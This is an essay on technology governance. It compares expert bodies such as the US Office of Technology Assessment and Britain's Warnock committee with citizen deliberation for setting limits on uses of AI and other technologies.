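# Expert Bodies and Citizen Deliberation in Setting Limits on AI Use

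## The two arrangements and how to compare them

A government that wants to attach conditions to the use of a technology, or ban it, can take advice from a body of experts or from an organised group of ordinary people. A typical question for either is whether a city should let software choose which benefit claims its inspectors investigate, which Amsterdam has had to decide for its own welfare office. Evidence can settle only some parts of that question, and much of the argument over who should give the advice is about how clearly those parts can be separated from the rest.

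Suppose a city has 10,000 claims, 300 of which contain a serious error, and its inspectors have time to check 1,000. If they pick at random, they will find about 30 of the 300 and investigate about 970 people whose claims are in order. If the software picks 1,000 claims that include 200 of the bad ones, the inspectors will find nearly seven times as many errors and investigate 800 people whose claims are in order. These differences are matters of fact that a careful trial can measure and a vote cannot change.

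The random draw, though, spreads its mistakes evenly, and the software may not. Say single parents are a fifth of all claimants and half of the 800. The city could tell its programmers to even this out, but the software would then catch fewer errors, perhaps 160 instead of 200. The size of that loss is again a matter of fact, but whether to accept it is a value conflict, a disagreement about what matters or who should bear a burden that more facts alone would not settle. The factual part also involves some choices of this kind. Before anyone could measure an error rate, somebody decided that a "serious error" covers an honest slip on a form as well as fraud, and that the software should look for overpayments and ignore people who receive less than the law allows them.

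### Who gives the advice, and with what force

An expert body is a standing or appointed group of people chosen for their specialist knowledge to advise on a technology or make decisions about it. Participatory assessment is an organised exercise in which lay or affected people learn about a technology, deliberate and give a judgment on it. Either arrangement can be used for technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society to improve policy.

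Expert bodies and citizen deliberation both vary in who takes part. A panel may consist of specialists, interest groups (such as a claimants' union or a software trade association), people whom the technology directly affects, or people chosen by lottery. Richard Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, reserves the word "citizen" for lay people, as distinct from representatives of organised groups. The distinction matters because the two kinds of panel discuss different things. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden 2019), a critique of technology assessment from within the field, notes that some workshops of organised groups focused mainly on start-up firms and regulation, whereas lay exercises discussed how a technology bears on the good life but rarely produced plans of action. Lay panels often take one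 of two forms. In a consensus conference, which was invented in Denmark, a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes a joint report. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population hears evidence, deliberates and votes on recommendations.

Both expert bodies and citizen deliberation can be centralised or distributed. Europe had 18 technology assessment agencies in 2010, according to Sclove's shorter article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and they formed a distributed network of experts that shared methods and ran some projects together. A national consensus conference is a single central panel of lay people. The National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008, an American exercise on the use of technology to enhance human abilities, fell between the two, with 74 lay people at six sites that each wrote their own findings before the organisers merged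 them. *The urban right to AI*, Rashid Mushkani's 2026 doctoral thesis from Montréal, proposes a very local design in which small deliberative cells are the unit of oversight for a city's AI systems.

The result may also inform a decision, recommend one or bind the government to it. Consensus conferences and most scientific committees only advise, while an agency with the power to license products decides. If a licensing agency has more effect than a one-off panel of volunteers, the difference is mostly due to the agency's legal powers.

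### The case for experts

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of health risks with that of its own experts. The public's five greatest worries included nuclear accidents, radioactive waste, dumps for hazardous materials and factories that polluted rivers, none of which the experts rated as a high concern. The experts did give high ratings to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked at the very bottom. In *The Laws of Fear*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2001) attributes much of the gap to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. In studies by the psychologist Paul Slovic, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein argues that such errors affect the law because officials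 answer to voters, and that policymakers should generally follow the science instead of the public.

Stephen Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, based on his 1992 Holmes Lectures at Harvard, adds an argument from consistency. Agencies that don't coordinate will spend heavily on small risks and neglect large ones. Todd Zubler (1994), in a review of the book, cites its comparison between a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins, which cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, and a rule on hazardous waste disposal, which cost $4.2 billion per life. Breyer, who soon afterwards joined the US Supreme Court, wanted a small central group of civil servants, with experience across several agencies and some insulation from politics, to set priorities for all of them. He answered the charge that this was undemocratic by arguing that one group with published criteria would replace many scattered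 decisions with a few choices that Congress and the public can follow. Pierce (2023) revives the plan on the same ground in *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*; OIRA is the White House office that reviews regulations.

An American agency must by law publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version, and a court can strike the rule down if it does not. A panel chosen by lottery to meet for three weekends has no comparable duty, and nobody can be held to account once it disbands.

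A reviewer of Sunstein's later book *Risk and Reason*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, pointed out that Sunstein must show not only that the public is wrong about risks but also that the cost-benefit experts are right. Stephen Williams, reviewing *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, complained that Breyer had left interest groups almost entirely out of his explanation, a serious gap in a proposal to concentrate authority in one place. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues go further in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They find that people's perceptions of risk follow their cultural worldviews, and that experts disagree among themselves for similar reasons. If fears express a view of the good society, cost-benefit analysis screens out factual mistakes but also detaches the law from what people want it to stand for. Kahan and colleagues concede that this might be the best thing about it, since it keeps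 a divisive kind of politics out of regulation. In the welfare example, the case for relying on experts is very strong on whether the software finds 200 errors or 120, but weak on the 400 single parents.

### The case for participation

Supporters of citizen deliberation usually complain that experts make value judgments without announcing them. Sclove makes this complaint about the technology assessment office that the US Congress used to have. He writes that its analysts routinely asked how a technology would affect economic growth, but not how it would affect work satisfaction, parenting or the power of companies over their workers. He accepts that analysis can rest on values, but objects that the office never said which ones it had chosen. He argues that lay people are better at this part of the work because they do not risk their professional standing when they say what they care about.

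In *Technologies of Humility*, a 2003 paper on citizens and the governing of science, Sheila Jasanoff names four matters that expert prediction tends to overlook: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Framing is the choice of which question a process may answer and which options it may consider. A panel using these headings to examine the welfare software would ask why the city is looking for overpayments at all, what a wrongful investigation does to a family with no savings, who gains and who loses, and how the city would find out that it had made a mistake.

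The second argument is that affected people know things that experts do not. A claimant with three part-time jobs can explain why her payslips never match, while the city's records show only a discrepancy. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, accordingly defends public engagement as more rigorous as well as more democratic. Hard evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for value judgments. Sclove's best example is a 2006 consensus conference in Boston on measuring industrial chemicals in people's bodies. The lay panel suggested that companies could use the data to develop safer substitutes, and a scientific journal later described the idea as important and new to the experts. The idea was good, but it is a single example and did not depend on the panel members' own experience.

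Participation can also hide values. Organisers select the participants, the briefing papers and the witnesses, and Lucivero and colleagues observe that they typically invite citizens to discuss ethics without inviting them to question how the experts chose and presented the facts. Andrew Stirling (2008), in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, argues that expert analysis and lay deliberation are "equally susceptible to instrumental framing", meaning that either can be designed to support a decision somebody already favours. He cares more about whether a process opens a debate up, by showing several defensible answers and what each assumes, or closes it down to one. Mushkani's studies with Montréal residents offer limited evidence of how far discussion produces agreement. Group discussion of street images brought ratings closer together on some criteria but left real disagreement on others,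 and people agreed less about inclusiveness than about features they could see. A panel that reports unanimity on the 400 single parents may have reached it, but readers should want to know whether anyone disagreed and what happened to their views.

### Routes of capture

Either kind of advice loses its value if the people it judges have steered it. George Stigler gave the classic account of this problem in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their essay on the article. He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. An informed public would vote down a policy like the American quotas on imported oil, which by his figures cost the country $5 billion a year. But the public can't vote on every such policy, so voters leave them to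 representatives with wide discretion, and a small group with a great deal at stake can influence those representatives. One of his tests concerned truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States where railways ran short hauls, and so competed directly with trucks, set tighter limits.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars after Stigler diagnosed capture far too easily. Every rule benefits somebody, so anyone looking for winners will find some. They ask anyone alleging capture to show three things: an account of the public interest that others could in principle refute, a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it should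 but is still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They call capture corrosive when firms get rules softened or left unenforced.

Their definition concerns regulated industries. An advisory process also has a sponsor with its own interests, so "capture" is used more broadly here to mean steering a public process away from the public's interests and toward those of its sponsor or the parties it is meant to judge.

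Lobbying is the most visible route to capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Thirteen named advocacy as a channel of industry influence, and 15 named agenda-setting, which means getting the right topics discussed. The experts worried most about absent, weak or lopsided regulation, which is largely corrosive capture. The interviews show where informed people look for capture but not how often it happens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups outside the AI industry that AI threatens and that might also pressure a central regulator, including schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies.

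Firms can also gain influence less visibly, by supplying information. Officials who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and in AI, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) emphasises, those are often the dominant firms. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. This counts against the idea that firms overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. However, trade associations often speak for the same firms, and companies can reach officials in other ways.

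Even without pressure from an industry, regulators who deal with it every day and may hope to work in it can come to see problems as people in the industry do. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because the older it grew, the more it would take the railways' view of things. Carpenter and Moss caution that later writers have quoted this prediction by an interested party as if it were a finding.

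The remaining routes of influence belong to the sponsor. A minister who dislikes an expert body's advice can wait for its members' terms to end and appoint friendlier ones, or close the body. A lottery panel is harder to stack, and hard to lobby in advance because nobody knows who will be on it. But it meets once to answer a question the sponsor wrote, and it has no authority to take up a different one later. If the city asks a panel how to make its fraud software fair, the panel probably won't say that the city should do without the software. Sclove warns against exercises that give a "veneer of legitimacy" to decisions already made.

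### Four tests

We can use the arguments above to decide what to look for once a real process has finished. Each test needs a standard that either an expert committee or a citizens' panel could pass or fail.

| Test | What counts as passing | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Policy changed in a way that it probably would not have without the advice | The government did what the advice recommended |
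| Surfacing of value conflicts | The process put the disagreement over burdens on record, with the losing side's reasons, so that whoever decided had to choose openly | A chapter on ethics, or a consensus that skipped the hard question |
| Resistance to capture | Parties with a stake, including the sponsor, had the chance to bend the result, and the membership, evidence and question held up | Nobody has proved capture |
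| Workability | The advice got the facts right and arrived before the decision, at a cost in proportion to the stakes | A good report that came too late |

Carpenter and Moss set the right burden of proof for an accusation of capture, but because intent is rarely documented, many cases will remain suspicions. On workability, Sclove estimates that participatory exercises typically take two to twelve months, and the six-site forum of 2008 cost about $500,000. Whether that is slow or expensive depends on how soon the decision must be made and what it is worth.

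Influence is the test that people most often get wrong. When a government adopts a panel's recommendation, there are at least three possible explanations besides persuasion. The government may have already intended the policy and wanted the panel's backing. It may have worded the question so that its preferred answer was the only sensible one. Or the panel, wanting to have influence, may have recommended what it guessed the government would accept. A high adoption rate, even a perfect one, is as consistent with these explanations as with real persuasion.

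Even a public acknowledgement is weak evidence that the input changed a decision. Tran and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Love of 854 American federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Officials may also drop a plan before a panel reports because they can see what it will say, and a list of adopted recommendations would miss that influence.

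Better evidence of influence comes from what an office planned before it received the advice. If the city's welfare office had announced the software, budgeted for it and set a launch date, then withdrew it after a panel objected, the panel probably influenced the decision. Officials' accounts or a comparison with a similar city that had no panel can strengthen that conclusion. If the office had already lost interest in the software, the withdrawal is very weak evidence of influence.

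## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

From 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for the US Congress. Members wanted their own expert body because the executive branch had most of the experts. Federal agencies proposed the big technical programmes and sent their own specialists to testify for them, and in 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took advice from the scientists who would spend the money. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's general research arm, traces the idea for the office through a decade of such complaints. The history is very detailed, but the service was a candidate to take over the office's work. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required the office to give Congress early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms.

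### How the office worked

A board of twelve members of Congress set the office's policy. Each chamber supplied three members from each party, so neither party could outvote the other, whatever the election results. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss the director early. The director sat on the board without a vote.

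A study could begin only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. Chairs could pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members. Ordinary members of Congress could not request a study directly.

The staff typically worked with an advisory panel of specialists and representatives of interested groups, hired contractors for expertise they lacked, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The office alone was responsible for the final text. In its reports, it described Congress's options and the advantages and drawbacks of each, but did not recommend one.

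Congress gave the office $2 million in its first budget and $21.3 million (about $33 million in 2019 prices) in its last full one. From 1985 the law capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to around 200 in the early 1990s. In 23 years it produced some 750 documents, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment usually took 18 months or more. Sclove, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the cost of a typical study at $700,000 to $1.4 million in 2010 prices.

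### The polygraph review

The office's work on the polygraph, or lie detector, is its closest precedent for limiting the use of machines to judge people. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. If the person reacts more strongly to questions about the crime than to other questions, the examiner infers a lie. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so the judgment depends on how the examiner interprets the pattern.

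Federal agencies gave about 23,000 polygraph tests in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973. In March 1983 President Reagan authorised agencies to test employees when investigating leaks of classified information, and the Defense Department drafted rules for screening staff who had access to the most sensitive secrets. People who refused could lose their clearance. Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked the office whether the tests worked.

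The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came nine months after it was requested, half the usual time. Its advisory panel of twelve included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official, a professor of information law, and the psychologists David Lykken and David Raskin, who disagreed publicly about how far to trust the test. The CIA, the FBI, the polygraph examiners' association and a civil liberties group were among those who supplied information or commented on drafts. The office seems to have consulted every interested party except the ordinary employees who would have to take the test.

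The office declined to give one figure for the polygraph's accuracy, because accuracy depended on how an agency used the test. For criminal investigations, where police already had a suspect, the office reviewed 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards. In these studies, the test correctly identified from about 35 to 100 percent of guilty people. The office concluded that the test did better than chance in such cases but that its errors could be considerable. It found only four relevant studies of screening, the testing of many people who are not under suspicion. All four had serious flaws, and the office concluded that nobody had shown the test to be valid for screening.

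The office also explained why screening would be a problem even with a much better machine. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the test is right 99 percent of the time. It will probably catch the spy, but it will also fail about ten of the 999 loyal employees, so ten of the eleven people who fail are innocent. If an agency gave the same test to 1,000 suspects, half of them guilty, it would wrongly accuse about five people and correctly accuse 495. The results differ only because the proportion of guilty people has changed. The same arithmetic applies to any system that searches a large population for something rare, including software that looks for fraud.

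Brooks and Horton had confined the question to scientific validity, so the foreword lists privacy, constitutional rights and ethics among the matters the office did not consider. On its own, the review did little to expose a value conflict. It reported how many innocent people a screening programme would accuse and left Congress to debate whether that was acceptable.

### From the review to the law of 1988

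Congress had that argument mostly about private employers, who by the late 1980s were giving over two million polygraph tests a year. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), 70 percent of these tests were for job applicants and 15 percent were random checks on staff. One witness estimated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year failed a test and suffered for it at work. The committee heard from unions, doctors, retailers, railways and the examiners themselves. Its bill banned private employers from using lie detectors for screening but let them test, under strict conditions, an employee they reasonably suspected of involvement in a specific loss, such as a theft. The House had passed its own bill by 254 votes to 158 in November 1987, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act became law in 1988.

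The committee quoted the office's conclusion that there was very little evidence for the test in screening. Its bill also followed the office in distinguishing screening from the investigation of a particular incident. The House bill instead exempted two industries, and an earlier Senate bill would have banned all testing by private employers. The senators wrote that they had deliberately sorted tests by the evidence for them and not by industry. This is good evidence that the office influenced the law's provisions, though the committee had other testimony that supported the same approach.

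The evidence that the office caused Congress to act at all is much weaker. Members had introduced almost 50 bills on polygraph testing since 1973, and the House Government Operations Committee had found the evidence for the polygraph inadequate in 1965 and again in 1976. Twelve states already prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. The American Polygraph Association (1988), the examiners' professional body, attributed the Act to more than 25 years of bills, hearings and claims. Congress might well have passed some limit without the review.

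The Act also left alone the practice that Brooks and Horton had asked about. It exempted government employers, because the committee reasoned that the Constitution already protects public employees, and it let intelligence agencies keep testing their contractors. The Energy Department used polygraphs to screen employees until October 2006. It stopped after a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had questioned the polygraph's validity, particularly for screening (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Academy's doubts matched what the office had concluded 19 years earlier with far less research to go on, which is a good sign of the office's competence. The delay also shows that an agency that favors a technique can be slow to act on a sound finding against it.

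Other evidence of the office's influence is thinner. Sclove reports that the office documented one study that helped the government save more than $500 million and another that helped save about $85 million, but the office had an incentive to overstate its successes. Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw its budget, told a hearing in 1979 that colleagues accused the office of producing mediocre studies that gathered dust in a warehouse. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports often arrived well after the decision had been made.

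### Missile defence

The office suffered more political damage from its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. After a study by Ashton Carter cast doubt on the plan, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique in 1984. Heritage praised the office's quality controls overall, but accused at least one of its divisions of putting the political goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. It also claimed that the study had disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the study's technical accuracy.

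The director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the missile defence study. They commended it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said in 2016 that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed and reported it.

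None of the reviewers was a good judge of the dispute. The missile-defence programme was assessing a critic of its own project, and Gibbons chose the people who cleared his own office. Heritage did make one useful point about procedure when it said it was most worried about studies that the bipartisan board had neither requested nor reviewed. The board's approval would have made its Republican members share responsibility for a finding, though it could not have made the finding more accurate.

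### Neutrality and its critics

The office had learned early to be careful about setting its own agenda. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad one, but the board resented this and he lasted barely a year, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, Gibbons, went back to answering requests from committees.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained this caution in a 1996 book on the office. An adviser who serves one person, such as a president, gains by taking that person's side. The office served both parties, both chambers and many committees, any of which could attack its budget, so taking sides would have pleased some and made enemies of the rest. Bimber therefore saw neutrality as a survival strategy as much as a professional virtue. *The Future of Technology Assessment* (Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, 2005)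 draws on Bimber to show the strategy's drawback. The founders had wanted an early-warning service that looked years ahead, but the office largely gave this up because some members of Congress saw no practical use in it and many conservatives suspected that forecasts were a first step toward regulation. An adviser that depends on a legislature for its money will also hesitate to raise subjects that the party in power would rather avoid. This is a mild form of capture by the sponsor, and a board with equal numbers from each party does not prevent it.

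Sclove complains that the office never said which values it had chosen, which implies that its neutrality was partly an illusion. He adds that it seldom asked how a technology might affect the conditions for democracy, such as a town's shared public life, or how several technologies might act together, and that it never found a way to gather the informed views of lay people. One former staff member called the charge that the office lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Fred Wood, who directed the polygraph project, also defended the panels, but conceded that they could fall short of full balance. The two sides are partly talking about different people, since the panels seated organised groups and Sclove means lay people. Sclove recommended adding consensus conferences on the Danish model, and he and several institutions launched a network of universities, museums and policy institutes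 to run such exercises outside Congress.

The reply is that members of Congress, the office's clients, were elected to choose among values and did not want anyone to do it for them. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University made a version of this argument in 2006. He wrote that the National Academies bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do, but members often want a trustworthy account of their options so that they can decide for themselves. The polygraph case supports him. Two members, one from each party, decided which questions to leave out, and the office listed the omissions on the first page of its report. The Senate committee then heard from both sides on who should bear the consequences of the test's errors.

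But the reply does not answer Sclove's point about framing. The staff decided which effects of a technology to study, and members of Congress saw only the results. A senator could not weigh a new machine's effect on job satisfaction if the staff had studied only its effect on productivity. The office could easily have met much of this objection by stating in each report which values it had used and which it had set aside, as it did for the polygraph. Lay panels would have been a much bigger change, and a risky one for an office that survived by appearing to have no policy preferences.

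### Closure

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink the federal government, beginning with Congress itself. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an article written before the closure, reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to abolish the office and argued that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, told the House that several agencies were doing very much the same work, but admitted in the same speech that the office had "done a good job".

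Senator Daniel Inouye disputed the charge of duplication. He said the General Accounting Office employed auditors, the research service was busy answering members' questions, and the budget office dealt with budgets. In *The OTA Legacy*, the office likewise distinguished its deeper, more technical studies from the rapid information the research service supplied.

Amo Houghton, supported by his fellow Republican Henry Hyde, proposed moving most of the office into the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut the office's budget from $22 million to $15 million and its jobs from 190 to 140. Sources disagree on whether the House adopted the proposal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's report describes the House as having adopted a transfer, while the research service's history states that Houghton's amendment did not pass. The Senate committee opposed a transfer because it thought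 a merger would substantially harm the research service. Congress provided $3.6 million to wind the office up, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law and could reopen if Congress funded it.

The office's neutrality did not prevent its closure, but it is less clear that neutrality itself failed. The office had survived the missile-defence dispute under a Republican president, and the case against it in 1995 was mainly about cost and duplication. Suspicion of bias certainly played some part. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, which the Congressional Research Service cites, called the belief that the office was biased the main reason Republicans opposed reviving it. The rules on who could request a study probably mattered more. Rodemeyer and colleagues point out that ordinary members had little direct contact with the office.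 Only committee chairs dealt with it regularly, and Democrats had held most of the chairs for most of its life. When the chairs changed hands, the office lost most of its clients at once, and few of the new members had any reason to value it.

### Successors and revival

Congress began rebuilding some of this capacity in 2002, when the General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, carried out a trial assessment of fingerprint and face recognition at the border. The agency, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it created a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with plans to grow from 49 staff to as many as 140. The unit shares GAO's reputation for careful work, but critics say that its reports offer few policy options and that GAO's culture is one of audits and investigations. The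 unit also shares GAO's budget. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to the whole agency, according to *OTA*, a web page from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for the old office's return. The committee's vote did not set the final budget.

Attempts to bring back the office itself have repeatedly failed. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). AI has since become a leading argument for revival. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, made that argument in the autumn of 2026. A rival plan, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would instead create a congressional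 science and technology adviser, as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019.

On 29 October 2026 four House Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), lists AI first among the technologies that Congress is poorly equipped to judge. According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. This responds to the old complaint that the OTA was slow, but the Congressional Research Service already provides quick answers, and the OTA's polygraph review, fast by its standards, took nine months. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry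 could serve for up to a year. That would bring in people who know current AI systems, but some of them would be judging an industry they were about to return to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a revived office will last only if members of Congress bring it questions early and repeatedly, which the old rules on requests discouraged. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors had about two months left in the congressional session to pass it.

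## Britain's limits on embryo research and mitochondrial donation

Since 1990 British law has made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A committee appointed by ministers proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament has never changed it. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country that specifically permits embryo research now applies some version of the limit. This is the strongest case for letting an expert body set a lasting boundary, although only some of the committee's members were experts on embryos.

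### The Warnock committee

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978. In IVF, an embryologist fertilises eggs outside the body and a doctor transfers an embryo to the womb. The treatment often leaves spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes two camps in the public debate that followed. One rejected all embryo research, and the other wanted scientists to be free to continue for as long as it was technically feasible.

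In July 1982 the government set up a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, ministers asked for policies and safeguards that took account of the "social, ethical and legal implications" of the new techniques. They kept abortion out of the committee's remit, which narrowed the debate, but the committee might never have agreed on other questions if it could have reopened the abortion law.

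*Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985) describes how the committee reached its answer. Many witnesses began by asking when life begins. Warnock thought this settled nothing, since eggs and sperm are also alive and human. She also thought that asking whether an embryo has rights, or is a person, disguised a question of value as a question of fact. The committee therefore asked directly how society ought to treat an embryo.

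Robert Edwards, one of the pioneers of IVF, argued that embryo research was right because embryos feel no pain and the research helps people. The committee accepted that the benefits were large but rejected pain as the test, because that test would allow a scientist to keep an embryo alive for weeks under anaesthetic. It also accepted that destroying an embryo might count as harm. The majority concluded that research was permissible only at the earliest stage, when the link between a few cells and a future baby was extremely remote. Warnock admitted that this judgment was intuitive and perhaps sentimental.

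Biology suggested where to draw the line. At about day 15 a band of cells called the primitive streak forms, the first sign of the body's layout. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, so it makes sense to speak of one individual. An American government ethics board had proposed the same 14 days in 1979. The committee chose a number of days because inspectors could enforce it. As Warnock later put it, "everyone can count up to 14", and anyone can keep and check records (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her). The limit also cost scientists very little. Keeping embryos alive was still hard, and 14 days seemed more than enough, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

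Seven of the 16 members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed all of it, arguing that an embryo is potentially a person and that the law should protect it as it protects actual people. Four others would have allowed research on spare embryos but not creating embryos for research. Warnock replied to the first group that an egg is also a potential person if certain conditions are met, and nobody thinks there is a duty to meet them. The dissenters answered that scientists deliberately create research embryos and then destroy them. She accepted that the two sides could not compromise.

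The committee passes the test of making value conflicts visible, and does so more clearly than expert bodies that report by consensus. It published the dissents alongside its recommendations, so ministers and MPs could see which objections they would be overruling. Warnock thought a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative. She also rejected a proposal by the philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells to fill such committees with trained ethicists, because she thought there was "no such thing as a moral expert". She claimed only that the members had had the time and evidence to think the question through.

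### From report to criminal law

In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing scheme similar to the one Warnock had proposed, while scientists and patients campaigned for research to continue. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

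The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 followed the committee's design closely. It requires a licence for each research project and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to issue licences and inspect laboratories and clinics. No licence can cover an embryo after 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Anyone who breaks this limit faces up to ten years in prison. The HFEA cannot relax the limit, so a laboratory that wants more time has to persuade Parliament.

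The Act also bars doctors, and anyone who has worked with embryos or funded embryo research, from serving as the authority's chair or deputy chair. People from those groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, so the authority always has specialists to consult but they can't outvote everyone else. Ruth Deech, a former chair, told the House of Lords that in her time the members included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers choose the lay members, though, so a government could still pick people who share its views.

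The committee's influence is unusually easy to see. MPs favoured a ban a few months after the report came out, yet the Act they eventually passed included the committee's proposals for licences, lay members, inspectors and a separate criminal offence. In the United States, by contrast, an ethics board proposed the same limit but Congress never made it law. The committee shares the credit with campaigners, who spent five years persuading MPs that the research was worthwhile. The settlement lasted, and in 2005 the Commons science committee called Warnock's approach to the embryo the most "ethically sound and pragmatic solution", according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

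### Mitochondrial donation

The authority's hardest later question was mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria release energy in cells and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. An embryologist can keep a mother from passing on these faults by moving the nuclear DNA from her egg, before or just after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, although the donor supplies only about 0.1 percent of it. A daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

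The law banned clinics from implanting such an embryo, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to lift the ban by regulation, with the approval of both Houses. The authority handled safety and public opinion separately, much as Britain had done for GM crops in 2003. A panel of scientists reviewed the techniques in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. It found no evidence that they were unsafe but kept asking for more experiments, and it did not support cautious use in patients until the last review.

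The public dialogue took place in 2012, at the request of ministers and with the help of Sciencewise, a government programme for public dialogue on science. It had five parts:

- workshops in three cities, where small groups recruited from a range of backgrounds met twice
- a survey of just under 1,000 people
- two open public meetings
- a focus group of patients
- an open questionnaire, which drew 1,836 responses

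The authority told the government in 2013 that there was general support for the treatment, provided it was safe enough and properly regulated. But most people who answered the open questionnaire were against it.

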